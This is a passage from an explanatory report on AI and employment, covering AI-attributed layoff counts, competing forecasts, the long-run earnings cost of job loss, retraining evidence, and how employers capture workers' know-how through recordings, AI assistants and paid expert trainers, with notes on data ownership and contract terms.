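Ide's argument also depends on the economy still needing human experts when today's juniors reach that stage. If it does, current cuts in junior hiring could make experts scarce in the 2030s and raise their pay. If AI can do expert work by then, the loss of training will matter much less to employers, and juniors will have lost both the training and the expert work it was meant to lead to. For a junior choosing between two offers, the quality of her colleagues may matter more than a few thousand in starting salary. A union that bargains over the number of trainee posts might also ask which teams those trainees will join.

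### What employers say when they cut jobs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. It counted 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71 per cent from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers cited AI for 20,992 of these, or 28 per cent, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same count. They attributed a third to market and economic conditions.

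The AI figure was more than 16 times October's, which implies that employers had blamed AI for only about 3 per cent of cuts in October. Yet in May, AI had been the most common reason for the third month running, according to *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026). The number of jobs AI can do does not fall and rise this sharply within months, but a few large announcements can move the count a long way. Some of these announcements describe plans that will take years. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

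The change in which companies cite AI as a reason for layoffs may be more informative. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite it, as well as technology companies.

From January to November, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Over the same period, all announced cuts fell by 41 per cent, to 692,510. Government cuts fell by 92 per cent after an exceptional 2025. That fall accounts for more than half of the overall drop and has little to do with AI.

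The fall in other cuts also inflates AI's share of the total, which rose from about 5 per cent to 21 per cent. If employers had cited AI for as many cuts as in 2025, its share would still have risen to about 9 per cent. The absolute number is the better guide. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, equal to less than one in a thousand American workers.

A firm might blame AI for cuts that have other causes. SIEPR notes that some companies seem to be reversing their pandemic hiring sprees or freeing up cash to invest in AI. In the second case, AI is part of the reason for the cuts, but it has not taken over anyone's work. Crediting AI with making the firm more efficient can also make a chief executive appear to have a strategy, when the alternative is admitting to having hired too many people. A company that fears a union dispute or angry customers has the opposite incentive, and may call an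 AI-related cut a reorganisation. Other employers are sincere but wrong, as the Commonwealth Bank seems to have been when it misjudged how much work remained for its customer service staff.

Measured effects across the economy are much smaller than the announcements suggest. SIEPR calculates that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 per cent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

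Layoff counts leave out people whom employers never hired, so the accountancy firm that went from 20 juniors to 16 would add nothing to Challenger's total. SIEPR reports that personnel managers told researchers AI's effects were clearer in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals. The count can therefore exaggerate AI's role in the dismissals it includes while missing much of AI's effect on people who were not laid off.

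A worker told that her job is being cut because of AI should ask which system will do the work, which of her tasks it already does, and whether the amount of work has gone up or down. If the employer cannot answer, she has grounds to question the redundancy, at least where the law requires a genuine reason.

### Three positions on what comes next

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the main forecasts into three groups: the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The groups disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and whether it will create enough new work.

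Those alarmed about displacement expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about ten years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the economist Anton Korinek has raised the possibility that the economy will stop needing labour. Their argument depends on AI becoming capable of most professional tasks, employers adopting it quickly, and too few new jobs appearing to replace those lost.

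The widening gap among young workers is the first sign that people worried about displacement would expect to see, and the shortfall at small Danish firms also fits their view. The lack of wider job loss is evidence against a collapse having already begun, but not against one later in the decade. So far, the evidence is strongest for the claim about AI's capability and weakest for the claim that there will be too few new jobs.

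Some researchers, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect similar changes to take several decades, and the economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will raise productivity much in the near term. They argue that AI still fails at long and complicated work, makes mistakes that people have to check for, and spreads slowly because organisations take years to reorganise.

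Stable overall employment and pay support the patient view, as does the finding that about half of Danish adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. The argument that AI struggles with long work is getting weaker. Tawil cites a test from March 2026 in which the best system completed only about 4 per cent of freelance projects to a human standard, but METR's estimates of the length of task AI can handle have roughly doubled since then. The patient view now depends more on slow adoption than on the limits of AI's abilities.

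Some optimists, like the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it removes through markets alone. Others, including David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, think this could happen if employers and governments use AI well. Brynjolfsson also helped produce the most influential evidence that young workers are losing out.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations has grown by about 10 per cent since late 2022, and SIEPR reports that job advertisements for software developers have recently grown faster than those for other occupations. Tawil reports that Finnish manufacturers that adopted automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 per cent. These findings are compatible with the excited view, but none of the recent growth is clearly due to AI, since the same occupations might have grown anyway.

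Up to mid-2026, the view that AI will change work slowly has best described the labour market as a whole. The view that change will be rapid has been closer for people trying to start a career in an exposed occupation. Tawil notes that both could prove right in sequence, if adoption is slow until some obstacle disappears and then speeds up. Someone with thirty years of work ahead has to take the prospect of rapid change more seriously than someone three years from retirement, who can reasonably plan on slow change.

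The figures also lag behind the technology. The ADP study ends in June 2026 and the Danish one in late 2025, before many of the strongest current AI systems existed. Monthly updates in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) help a little. Richardson reported there that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 per cent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed grew by 1.1 per cent.

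An experienced worker should watch whether people her age in occupations exposed to AI start leaving their jobs faster than those in other occupations. A rise in dismissals among established staff would be new, and would suggest that employers now find experience less costly to replace, whereas a further fall in junior hiring would mostly extend a trend already several years old.

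## Estimating what losing the role would cost

Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs so far, but they often have a lot to lose. If the insurance analyst earns 128 and could earn 80 elsewhere, losing her job costs her 48 a year for as long as that gap lasts. For long-serving employees, the gap often lasts ten years or more, even if they did nothing wrong and soon found another job.

Part of the reason is that some skills are worth money to only one company. The analyst may know which brokers send incomplete claims and how to get a usable report out of an old database, and no other insurer will pay her for that. If her employer paid more than others would because it was unusually profitable or generous, she also loses the extra pay. If some of her pay was deferred to later years, she loses those years and starts again with no seniority. Finally, a job she has kept for fifteen years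 probably suits her better than the best one she can find in three months.

### What happened after mass layoffs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used Pennsylvania payroll records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who left an employer after at least six years. Some had probably resigned or performed badly, so the study concentrated on those who left firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 per cent since the late 1970s, and compared them with long-serving workers who kept their jobs.

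Six years after leaving, these workers still earned less than expected, with a shortfall equal to 25 per cent of their old pay. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. Unemployment explains little of this, because the sample included only people who earned some wages in every calendar year. Those who left healthier firms lost about half as much at first and recovered within three to five years.

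The workers' pay had started to fall about three years before they left. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that measuring the loss against the final year's pay would have underestimated it by nearly half. A worker whose raises stopped when her employer began automating should therefore measure her loss from before that point.

Former manufacturing workers who found a job in the same narrow industry still earned 20 per cent less than expected, and those who left manufacturing earned 38 per cent less. Much of the loss therefore came from leaving their particular employer, though the data could not show exactly what the workers had lost. Lost seniority seems unlikely to explain all of it, because pay would then have risen unusually fast as people built up seniority in their new jobs, and it did not.

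Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost jobs in the 2007–2009 recession. They found that most of the earnings loss came from lower hourly wages, and only 17 per cent from leaving an employer that generally paid well. That leaves a large role for skills specific to one employer and for the fit between worker and employer, which are hard to see in a salary survey.

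Workers tend to lose much more when they are laid off during high unemployment. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American Social Security records to estimate twenty years of lost earnings for men aged 50 or under. These men had at least three years' service and lost their jobs in mass layoffs at firms with 50 or more staff. Their average loss was worth 1.7 years of their old pay. The loss was 1.4 years when national unemployment was below 6 per cent and 2.8 years when it was above 8 per cent. Women lost an average of 1.5 years' pay.

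These figures describe the more serious job losses. Davis and von Wachter note that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little financial hardship. Including people who left other firms voluntarily or in small layoffs in the comparison group also lowers their estimated loss by about a quarter. But the estimates leave out harms other than lost pay. Among long-serving men who lost jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, death rates rose by up to 100 per cent in the short term. If the later, smaller increase lasted for life, it would shorten life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years. These men lost their jobs during an especially deep recession, but researchers have also found higher mortality after job loss in Sweden and Norway, which have universal health insurance.

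### When technology has changed the occupation

Someone who has used the same methods for years can keep her job while new vacancies in her occupation start to require different skills. She may discover the change only when she has to apply for a new job. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss, largely because of these changed requirements.

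One study measured how much the share of online job advertisements asking for computer or software skills rose in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with the pay of 6,742 people before and after they lost a job. For each additional standard deviation of increase in a person's old occupation, pay after the job loss was about 3.4 per cent lower. The effect was similar for younger and older workers, and for those with more and less education.

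It was also about as large among people who were out of work for seven weeks or less, so their skills had probably fallen behind while they were still employed. Among people who changed occupation, nearly 80 per cent of those from the fastest-changing occupations moved down to one that used computers less, compared with 30 per cent of those from the slowest-changing. Yet average pay in the fast-changing occupations rose more than elsewhere, and their share of employment did not shrink. An occupation can therefore look healthy in official statistics while people who lose jobs in it do badly.

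If AI instead lowers the skill her job requires, the analyst will still qualify for her old occupation, but it will probably pay less, as happened to inventory clerks.

Most workers at a firm that automates do not lose their jobs, so the average cost per worker is much smaller than the cost to those who do. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) linked Dutch firms' spending on automation to their employees' records, and used sudden jumps in that spending to date each firm's automation. Over the next five years, existing staff lost wages equal to 9 per cent of one year's earnings on average, mainly because they worked fewer days. The average would also be 9 per cent if one person in ten lost 90 per cent of a year's pay and the other nine lost nothing.

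The losses were larger at smaller firms and among older workers. Bessen and colleagues found no such losses after firms invested in computers, so the type of technology matters. *Automatic Reaction*, an early version of the study, reports that unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of the lost wages, and that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs did, and more gradually. The data cover 2000 to 2016, before generative AI.

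### Putting a figure on one job

To compare a loss spread over many years with a sum of money today, economists calculate its *present value*. At 5 per cent interest, 48 due in a year is worth 45.7 now, because 45.7 invested today would grow to 48. The same amount due in ten years is worth only 29.5. If the analyst loses 48 at the end of each of the next ten years, the total is worth

48 × (1 − 1.05^−10) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 371

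which is nearly three years of her old pay. An interest rate of 2 per cent would raise the figure to 431.

If AI also lowers what she could earn elsewhere from 80 to 60, she loses 68 a year.

| | Outside option stays at 80 | Outside option falls to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the first year | 48 | 68 |
| Present value if the loss stays the same for ten years | 371 | 525 |
| Present value if the loss shrinks steadily to nothing over ten years | 219 | 310 |

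Which row is more realistic depends on how well she recovers. The 219 equals 1.7 years of her old pay, which happens to match the average Davis and von Wachter found, though theirs covers twenty years. The 371 is more realistic for someone with unusually specialised knowledge, or someone too close to retirement to catch up. Six months without work would add nearly 40 to either figure, before any unemployment benefit. The loss in take-home pay is smaller after income tax, but lost pension contributions add to the total loss.

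The estimate also depends on what she would have earned had she kept the job. Suppose the employer's new system would have cut her pay from 128 to 92 even if she had stayed. Dismissal then costs her only another 12 a year, or about 93 over ten years after discounting. She would have lost the other 36 a year, worth 278, whether or not she was dismissed. An employer discussing compensation will prefer to count only the 93, but her union can reply that the same system caused both losses.

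The calculation so far assumes that she will certainly lose the job. If she thinks the chance is one in five, the expected loss is a fifth of 371, or about 74. That figure is reasonable for comparing her job with a safer one that pays less, but it is a poor guide to how much she should save, because if she loses the job she will lose the full 371.

### When every employer buys the same system

The analyst's outside option is worth less if a software company sells the same system to the whole industry, because other insurers then need fewer analysts at the same time as hers does. The analysts they dismiss compete with her for vacancies. Some will look for work outside insurance, which can push down pay in the jobs she might fall back on.

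Past job losses give some idea of what losing the role would cost. Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* finds that the cost of losing a job falls almost entirely on people who then change occupation. This may be partly because people with good offers in their old occupation tend to take them, so those who change are more often people with worse options. The economist Sarah Bana avoids this problem by looking at whether the old occupation was growing or shrinking. Workers from shrinking occupations were out of work for longer and earned less afterwards.

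Recessions are an imperfect guide to the cost of losing a role to AI, because demand for most kinds of work eventually returns after a recession. Demand may never return for a skill that every employer can buy as software, so the table row where the loss disappears within ten years could be too optimistic.

Slow adoption would reduce her loss. If the other insurers took three years to install the system, the analyst might earn 80 for those three years and 60 for the next seven. Her loss would then be 471 instead of 525. The delay would help her more if she used it to find a different kind of work, since a job with another insurer would soon be exposed to the same system. Cheaper insurance could also attract enough new customers to keep analysts in demand. Even if it did not, a generally tight labour market would help her.

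### What retraining adds

A worker whose skill has lost value everywhere may need a new one. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matches people whose training was paid for by the main American workforce programme between 2012 and 2024 with similar workers who asked for help but received only job search assistance. Training raised quarterly earnings for people from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–2024.

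Most of the increase came from people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and less came from courses that taught people to work with AI. In the study's first version, which used data to 2023, trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs still gained, but about 29 per cent less than exposed workers who trained for something more general. An "AI skills" course may therefore not be the best choice for someone whose job AI is taking over.

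A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year. If the analyst's figures are in thousands of dollars, it would raise her outside option from 60 to 72 and reduce her ten-year loss by about 93. There are several reasons not to count on that much:

- Nobody assigned the training at random. Caseworkers helped to decide who got it, and they may have picked people who would have done well anyway.
- The first version included only people with earnings in every quarter observed, so it could not show whether training helps people find a job at all.
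- It followed them for just three quarters after the programme, so a ten-year gain is a guess.
- The trainees had earned around $40,000 a year, and the same courses may do less for a specialist on three times as much.

In the first version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues also found that the gains from retraining came mostly from the years when employers were struggling to fill vacancies. They suggest that a certificate helps most when firms have to consider applicants they would normally turn down. If AI displaced many people at once, more workers would need retraining, but employers could be choosier and the gains might be smaller.

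### Who is best placed to recover

Two people with the same exposure score can face very different losses. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. The index combines workers' savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer to other occupations, and how many suitable jobs there are where they live.

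Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median on this index. They include many managers and professionals with savings and widely useful skills. Another 6.1 million, about 4 per cent of the workforce, work in highly exposed occupations that score in the bottom quarter, most of them in clerical and administrative jobs. An official with a limited budget for helping displaced workers would reach more of the people who need help by starting with this group than by prioritising workers by exposure alone.

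Some evidence supports each part of the index. Manning and Aguirre cite a finding that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. In another study they cite, workers who moved to jobs requiring more skill caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to jobs requiring less skill never did. Savings let people keep paying their bills and search for longer, but most studies find that a longer search raises the next wage little or not at all.

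The effect of education is harder to interpret. In one American study, wages fell by 20 per cent for displaced graduates and by 3 per cent for displaced workers who had not finished high school, presumably because the graduates had more specialised skills. A Swedish study, however, found smaller losses among the better educated. A well-paid professional may also lose more money than a clerk but be less likely to run out of it.

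The index describes occupations, so it can be badly wrong about a particular person, such as a heavily indebted 60-year-old lawyer in a small town. It may also overstate the prospects of professionals as a group. It gives more weight to skills that transfer to growing occupations, but uses official employment projections to identify them. The insurance analyst's skills might transfer well to accounting or market research, but if AI shrinks those occupations too, her score will have overstated how easily she can move.

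## How a worker's know-how becomes the employer's asset

The insurance analyst is paid partly for knowing things nobody has written down, such as which brokers send incomplete claims. Her employer would lose that knowledge if she left, which weakens the employer's fallback. *Know-how capture* means recording how people work so that an AI system can learn to do their work. If it succeeds, the employer keeps much of what she knows even if she leaves.

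### From records to a working system

Capturing a worker's know-how starts with records of their work, such as chats, calls, case files or screen recordings. Someone labels the records to show which work went well. A developer then trains a model on the labelled records, or lets an existing model search them while it works. Other people use the resulting system, or it does the work by itself.

An employer may have years of useful records before it announces any AI project, because employers have often been recording work for other reasons, such as security or checking quality. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which about 90 per cent of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way. Three-quarters of firms collected data this way, and nine in ten of those gave workers no way to opt out. In Cullen and colleagues' own survey of 1,039 American workers, 35 per cent believed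 their employer recorded audio and 26 per cent believed it recorded screens. Fewer than half had received a formal policy on what data the employer could collect or how it could use that data.

Labels matter because they distinguish good work from bad in the records. A label can describe the result, such as whether the customer's problem went away, or the person, such as whether the employer rates them as a top performer. Records from better workers are more useful.

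Training adjusts a general model, which has already learned language from public text, using the firm's own examples. The hospital group NYU Langone trained a model this way on ten years of notes by its doctors and nurses. Letting a model look up old case notes instead is usually cheaper, and it is easier to undo because the model loses access to the notes once the firm deletes them. Deleting notes does not change a model that has already been trained on them.

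Ordinary software needs a programmer to spell out each rule, so it can't use knowledge that people can't put into words. A model that learns from examples doesn't need those rules. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of an email refusing someone a raise. A language model can make it sound professional because it has processed many such emails, although no programmer defined "professional".

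Suppose one broker tends to leave out the repair quote when it sends everything in a single file, so the analyst usually phones before she values those claims. No manual mentions this, and she might not think of it if asked to describe her job. But her case files contain hundreds of examples of a single file followed by a call and a quick settlement. A model trained on those files will tend to suggest the call.

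An employer can capture only know-how that leaves a trace. If she learned about the missing quotes over lunch with the broker, her files show what she did but not why. A model may then keep suggesting the call after the broker has fixed the problem. A lot of know-how seems to be outside employers' records. More than 80 per cent of the workers in Cullen and colleagues' survey said they knew things about dealing with clients that their employer had not documented, and about 60 per cent had work-related information in personal messages or AI chats on private accounts.

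### What happened in customer support

The best evidence that employers can capture workers' know-how comes from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,172 customer support agents. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave many of them an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents, though they could ignore it. The developer had trained the assistant on past chats labelled by outcome. It had also flagged the chats of agents the company considered top performers, so that the assistant would pick up habits that are hard to measure, such as asking good questions before settling on a diagnosis.

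The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, licences were limited, and managers avoided training a whole team at once because customers would have had to wait. The average share of a team with access rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to about 70 per cent in January 2021. The economists could therefore compare how each agent's work changed after getting the assistant with how the work of colleagues without it changed over the same months. Managers chose who got it first, which could have biased the result, but 22 agents who had received the assistant in an earlier randomised pilot showed similar gains.

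On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems than before, and both their success rate and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with more than a year's experience also gained nothing.

New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Some of this gain was real learning, since agents who had followed the suggestions closely kept working faster when the system was down. Weaker agents also began to write more like the strongest ones, although the economists call this evidence only suggestive.

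The AI assistant hardly changed the value that the best agents brought in, but it probably reduced what the employer would lose if one of them left, because a newcomer could now replace them sooner. Those agents had supplied many of the examples that made this possible.

The study reports no payment for those examples. Agents typically earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for speed and solved problems, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of take-home pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no individual pay records, so they could not measure whether anyone's earnings changed. Managers thought the assistant might have raised some bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. A top agent whose output had not changed would then find the bonus harder to earn. The study suggests that paying people to contribute to AI training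 could become important.

The tool in the study used very old technology, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify as GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and it could only suggest replies to a person. The 15 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do, and the study is more useful as evidence that capture can spread one worker's methods to others. The finding about top agents may be less dated, since *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how the best agents work.

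Employers have to keep capturing know-how because products and customers change. In the American study, top agents followed the AI's suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. They may have produced fewer original answers for the next version of the AI to learn from. One manager said that some contact centres already had skilled staff reviewing the suggestions and writing better ones. Such work gives experts some bargaining power as long as new kinds of problems keep arriving.

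### Recording at Meta

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its American staff used their computers, with the stated purpose of training AI. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal memos, describes the software, called the Model Capability Initiative. It logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. One memo said Meta's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Andy Stone, a spokesman, said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and had safeguards for sensitive content.

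Another memo, by the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described teaching AI something closer to professional judgement than how to use a dropdown menu. Bosworth wanted AI agents to do most of the work while staff directed and reviewed them, and to learn from the points where staff stepped in. Corrections make especially good training examples because they pair what the system did with what an expert would have done instead. Moving staff from doing the work to checking it may therefore speed up the transfer of their know-how, even though it can look like a promotion to safer work.

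Bosworth told an employee who asked about opting out that this wasn't possible on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which compiles reporting by The Verge, WIRED and others. By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition. A memo let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026).

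Meta paused the whole programme on 22 June because it had let everyone at the company see sensitive data, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data. The programme was still suspended on 11 September, and Meta said any return would be optional.

Meta also cut about a tenth of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people, on 20 May. The recording had been running for only a month by then, which is very little time to build replacements for 8,000 people. Token Runner found contradictory accounts of whether the recordings had trained any model. The case is good evidence of what a large employer wanted to do with its staff's know-how, but it doesn't show that the recordings replaced anyone.

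### Experts paid by the hour

AI companies also buy know-how directly. Mercor, a San Francisco startup, places doctors, lawyers and other professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). In a typical task, the professional has a model draft a legal brief or a financial memo and grades the result against a *rubric*, a detailed list of what a good answer needs. For an insurance claim, a rubric might give three points for noticing that the repair quote is missing and take away five for valuing the claim without it. Software can then reuse the expert's judgement by applying the same rubric to thousands of further attempts.

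The rates vary widely. Fortune (2026) found an average of $86 an hour on Mercor's website, while a Financial Times profile summarised by Ben's Bites put the average at $95, with some radiologists earning up to $375. In October 2026, Mercor advertised $60 to $180 for its pool of finance experts. People who did less specialised work, rating Google's AI answers through contracting firms, earned $18 to $22 an hour in 2025.

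A high hourly rate may not add up to a good salary, because the hours are uncertain. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Mercor pays more than 30,000 contractors upwards of $4 million a day. That averages roughly $130 each per day, or about an hour and a half of work at the average rates, and would come to a little under $49,000 over a full year. Mercor's own figure from May, more than $2 million a day, implies about half as much. Some contractors work 40 hours a week or more, so many others must earn very little.

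The work can also end quickly. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, found that the models learned from her corrections within about a week and no longer needed them. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot, saying it no longer needed most generalists, though it planned to hire more specialists.

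Unlike the support agents, experts who train AI models by the hour know the purpose and the pay before they start. But they are normally paid for their time, so they earn nothing more however long the model uses what it learned.

The buyer is also different, since it is an AI developer rather than the employer. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains that companies do not want to hand over data that would let AI developers automate their business, so the developers hire former employees who know how the work is done. A developer that buys know-how from one of the analyst's former colleagues can sell it to every insurer, which lowers what the analyst could earn elsewhere even if she never trains an AI herself.

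### Who owns the records

Under US copyright law, what employees create for their job is a *work made for hire*, so the employer owns the copyright from the start. Freelance work qualifies only if it is one of certain kinds of commissioned work and both sides have signed an agreement saying it is made for hire, which is why freelance contracts often transfer the copyright explicitly.

A log of mouse clicks may not be creative enough for copyright protection. The employer usually controls the log anyway because it owns the computers and keeps the files. Cullen and colleagues explain that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work generates, and that state privacy laws often exclude such data. California is an important exception. Since 2023, its privacy law has let employees of larger businesses ask what personal information their employer holds about them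 and, with many exceptions, have it deleted. The law does not entitle them to a share of the money made from a model trained on it.

The worker still keeps the skill itself. The analyst can take her general ability to value claims to another insurer, but not her employer's confidential information. A non-compete clause may also delay her move where the law allows one.

European law does not make workers the owners of their records either, but it restricts what employers can do with them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including an employee. An employer needs a legal basis for using this information, must tell staff what it is for, and may collect no more than that purpose requires. Employers cannot freely reuse security recordings to train an AI system, because the new purpose generally has to be compatible with the original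 one. Regulators are also sceptical of employees' consent as a legal basis, since employees can rarely refuse freely.

Under the GDPR, workers can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, object to its use or have it erased. Some countries go further. In Germany, a works council elected by staff has a say over the introduction of technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, so a programme like Meta's, which covered only American staff, would have been much harder to run there. But the GDPR stops applying once data are truly anonymous, and a model can learn a good deal about how to value claims from files that no longer identify the analyst. The GDPR also doesn't require the employer to pay her for those files.

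### What to look for in a contract

The terms that matter are often spread across the employment contract, the staff handbook and the monitoring policy.

| Subject | What to check |
|---|---|
| Work product | Whether it includes recordings, AI prompts and corrections as well as finished work |
| Monitoring | Whether the stated purposes include AI training, or something broad such as "business improvement" |
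| Outside suppliers | Whether a software company may use the records to train products that it sells to rivals |
| Voice and image | Whether the employer may imitate them, and whether that right ends with the job |
| After leaving | How long the employer may keep and use the records |
| Other work | Whether the worker may train AI for someone else |
| Promises by freelancers | Whether they must guarantee that nothing they supply belongs to a former employer, and pay if it does |

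The clause about outside suppliers is easy to overlook and could be the most costly, because it can affect what the analyst would earn at every other insurer. The freelancer's guarantee also needs care, since AI developers may want a former employee because of what she knows about her old company, and some of that may be confidential.

If an American worker's contract doesn't mention AI training, the employer can usually go ahead with it. The employer can often change its handbook without workers' agreement too. Some unions, however, have negotiated limits on how employers use recordings. A worker who hears about a new monitoring tool or AI assistant should ask in writing which records it will use, whether they will train a model, and who else will get that model. She has more bargaining power before the training, while the employer still needs what she knows.

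## Deciding whether to help train the replacement

Helping to train a system may bring the insurance analyst a bonus and keep her employed while the training lasts, but it will probably lower what she can ask for later. If she holds back, the system learns less, but her own work may suffer and her employer may dismiss her.

### Holding back on the factory floor

Workers faced a similar choice long before AI. In the early twentieth century, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers into factories with stopwatches and notebooks to record what workers knew about each job, as Sarah O'Connor recounts in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026). Taylor complained that workers worked slowly on purpose, but he understood why. Many earned a fixed rate for each part, and employers often cut the rate when they saw workers earning a lot.

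Suppose a machinist earns $1 a part and makes 10 parts an hour, though she could make 15. If she starts making 15, management may cut the rate to 67 cents, and she would then have to keep up that pace to earn the same $10 an hour as before. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Good performance leads to tougher terms, so people hide how well they could perform.

The sociologist Donald Roy saw workers hold back output while he was a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. On jobs with generous rates, the operators produced enough to earn about $1.25 an hour for the shift and then idled, because they expected management to retime any job that paid more. A man who went faster endangered everyone's rate, so the others pressed him to slow down.

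A drill operator who had shown too much still had a job, since somebody had to run the drill. The analyst may lose hers, and she cannot take back case files that have already trained a model. Holding back can also be harder for her. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI assistant's logs and memory keep a worker's corrections and examples even if nobody trains a model on them. If a company organises its work around such an assistant, she may have to give up a tool she needs for her job in order to withhold what she knows.

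### What workers do when they find out

In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues tested whether people share less once they know that records of their work can train AI. They showed each of the 1,039 workers in their survey one of two short videos, chosen at random. Both videos described AI handling customer calls, filing expenses and making slides, but only one explained that such systems can learn from recordings of people doing those tasks.

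The workers then said how willing they would be to record a demonstration for their employer, write detailed documentation, accept more monitoring, hand over work information from their private messages, or hand over work information from their AI chats. An index of unwillingness across these five requests was 35 per cent higher among those who had seen the explanation. This rise is relative, so an increase from 20 to 27 per cent of workers would count as 35 per cent. Only one of the five differences was statistically significant by itself at the usual 5 per cent level.

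All these answers were about what people intended to do. Workers who had seen the explanation were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could easily be chance. They asked for $13 more than the others to take a long survey that would train an AI survey-taker, but that difference could easily be chance too, and it fell to $4 after a reminder that somebody else might do it for less.

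A newer version of the study offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41 per cent of those who had seen the explanation refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others. This is better evidence because refusing cost them money, though giving up $10 from a side job is much easier than risking a salary.

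Most people still shared, as did most of the professionals in one experiment. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 managers, salespeople, marketers and human resources staff a realistic task from their own field. A language model turned their answers, reasoning and conversations into a reusable guide. Participants were randomly told that the users would be either people or AI systems, then decided whether an organisation could reuse the material.

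Of the 31 participants asked to consider sharing their knowledge with people, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 (77 per cent) asked to consider sharing it with AI. The AI group worried more about losing control of their knowledge and about being replaced. Decisions about contributing to a real repository were broadly similar. The sample is small and nobody's own job was at stake, so the 77 per cent is weak evidence of how many would agree if their employer asked.

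Surveys also find open resistance. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, links the sabotage to a theory of Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI is squeezing wages without reducing the number of jobs. But workers may also undermine a system because it works badly, and a survey cannot separate the two motives unless it includes a question about why workers did it.

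### When holding back hurts both sides

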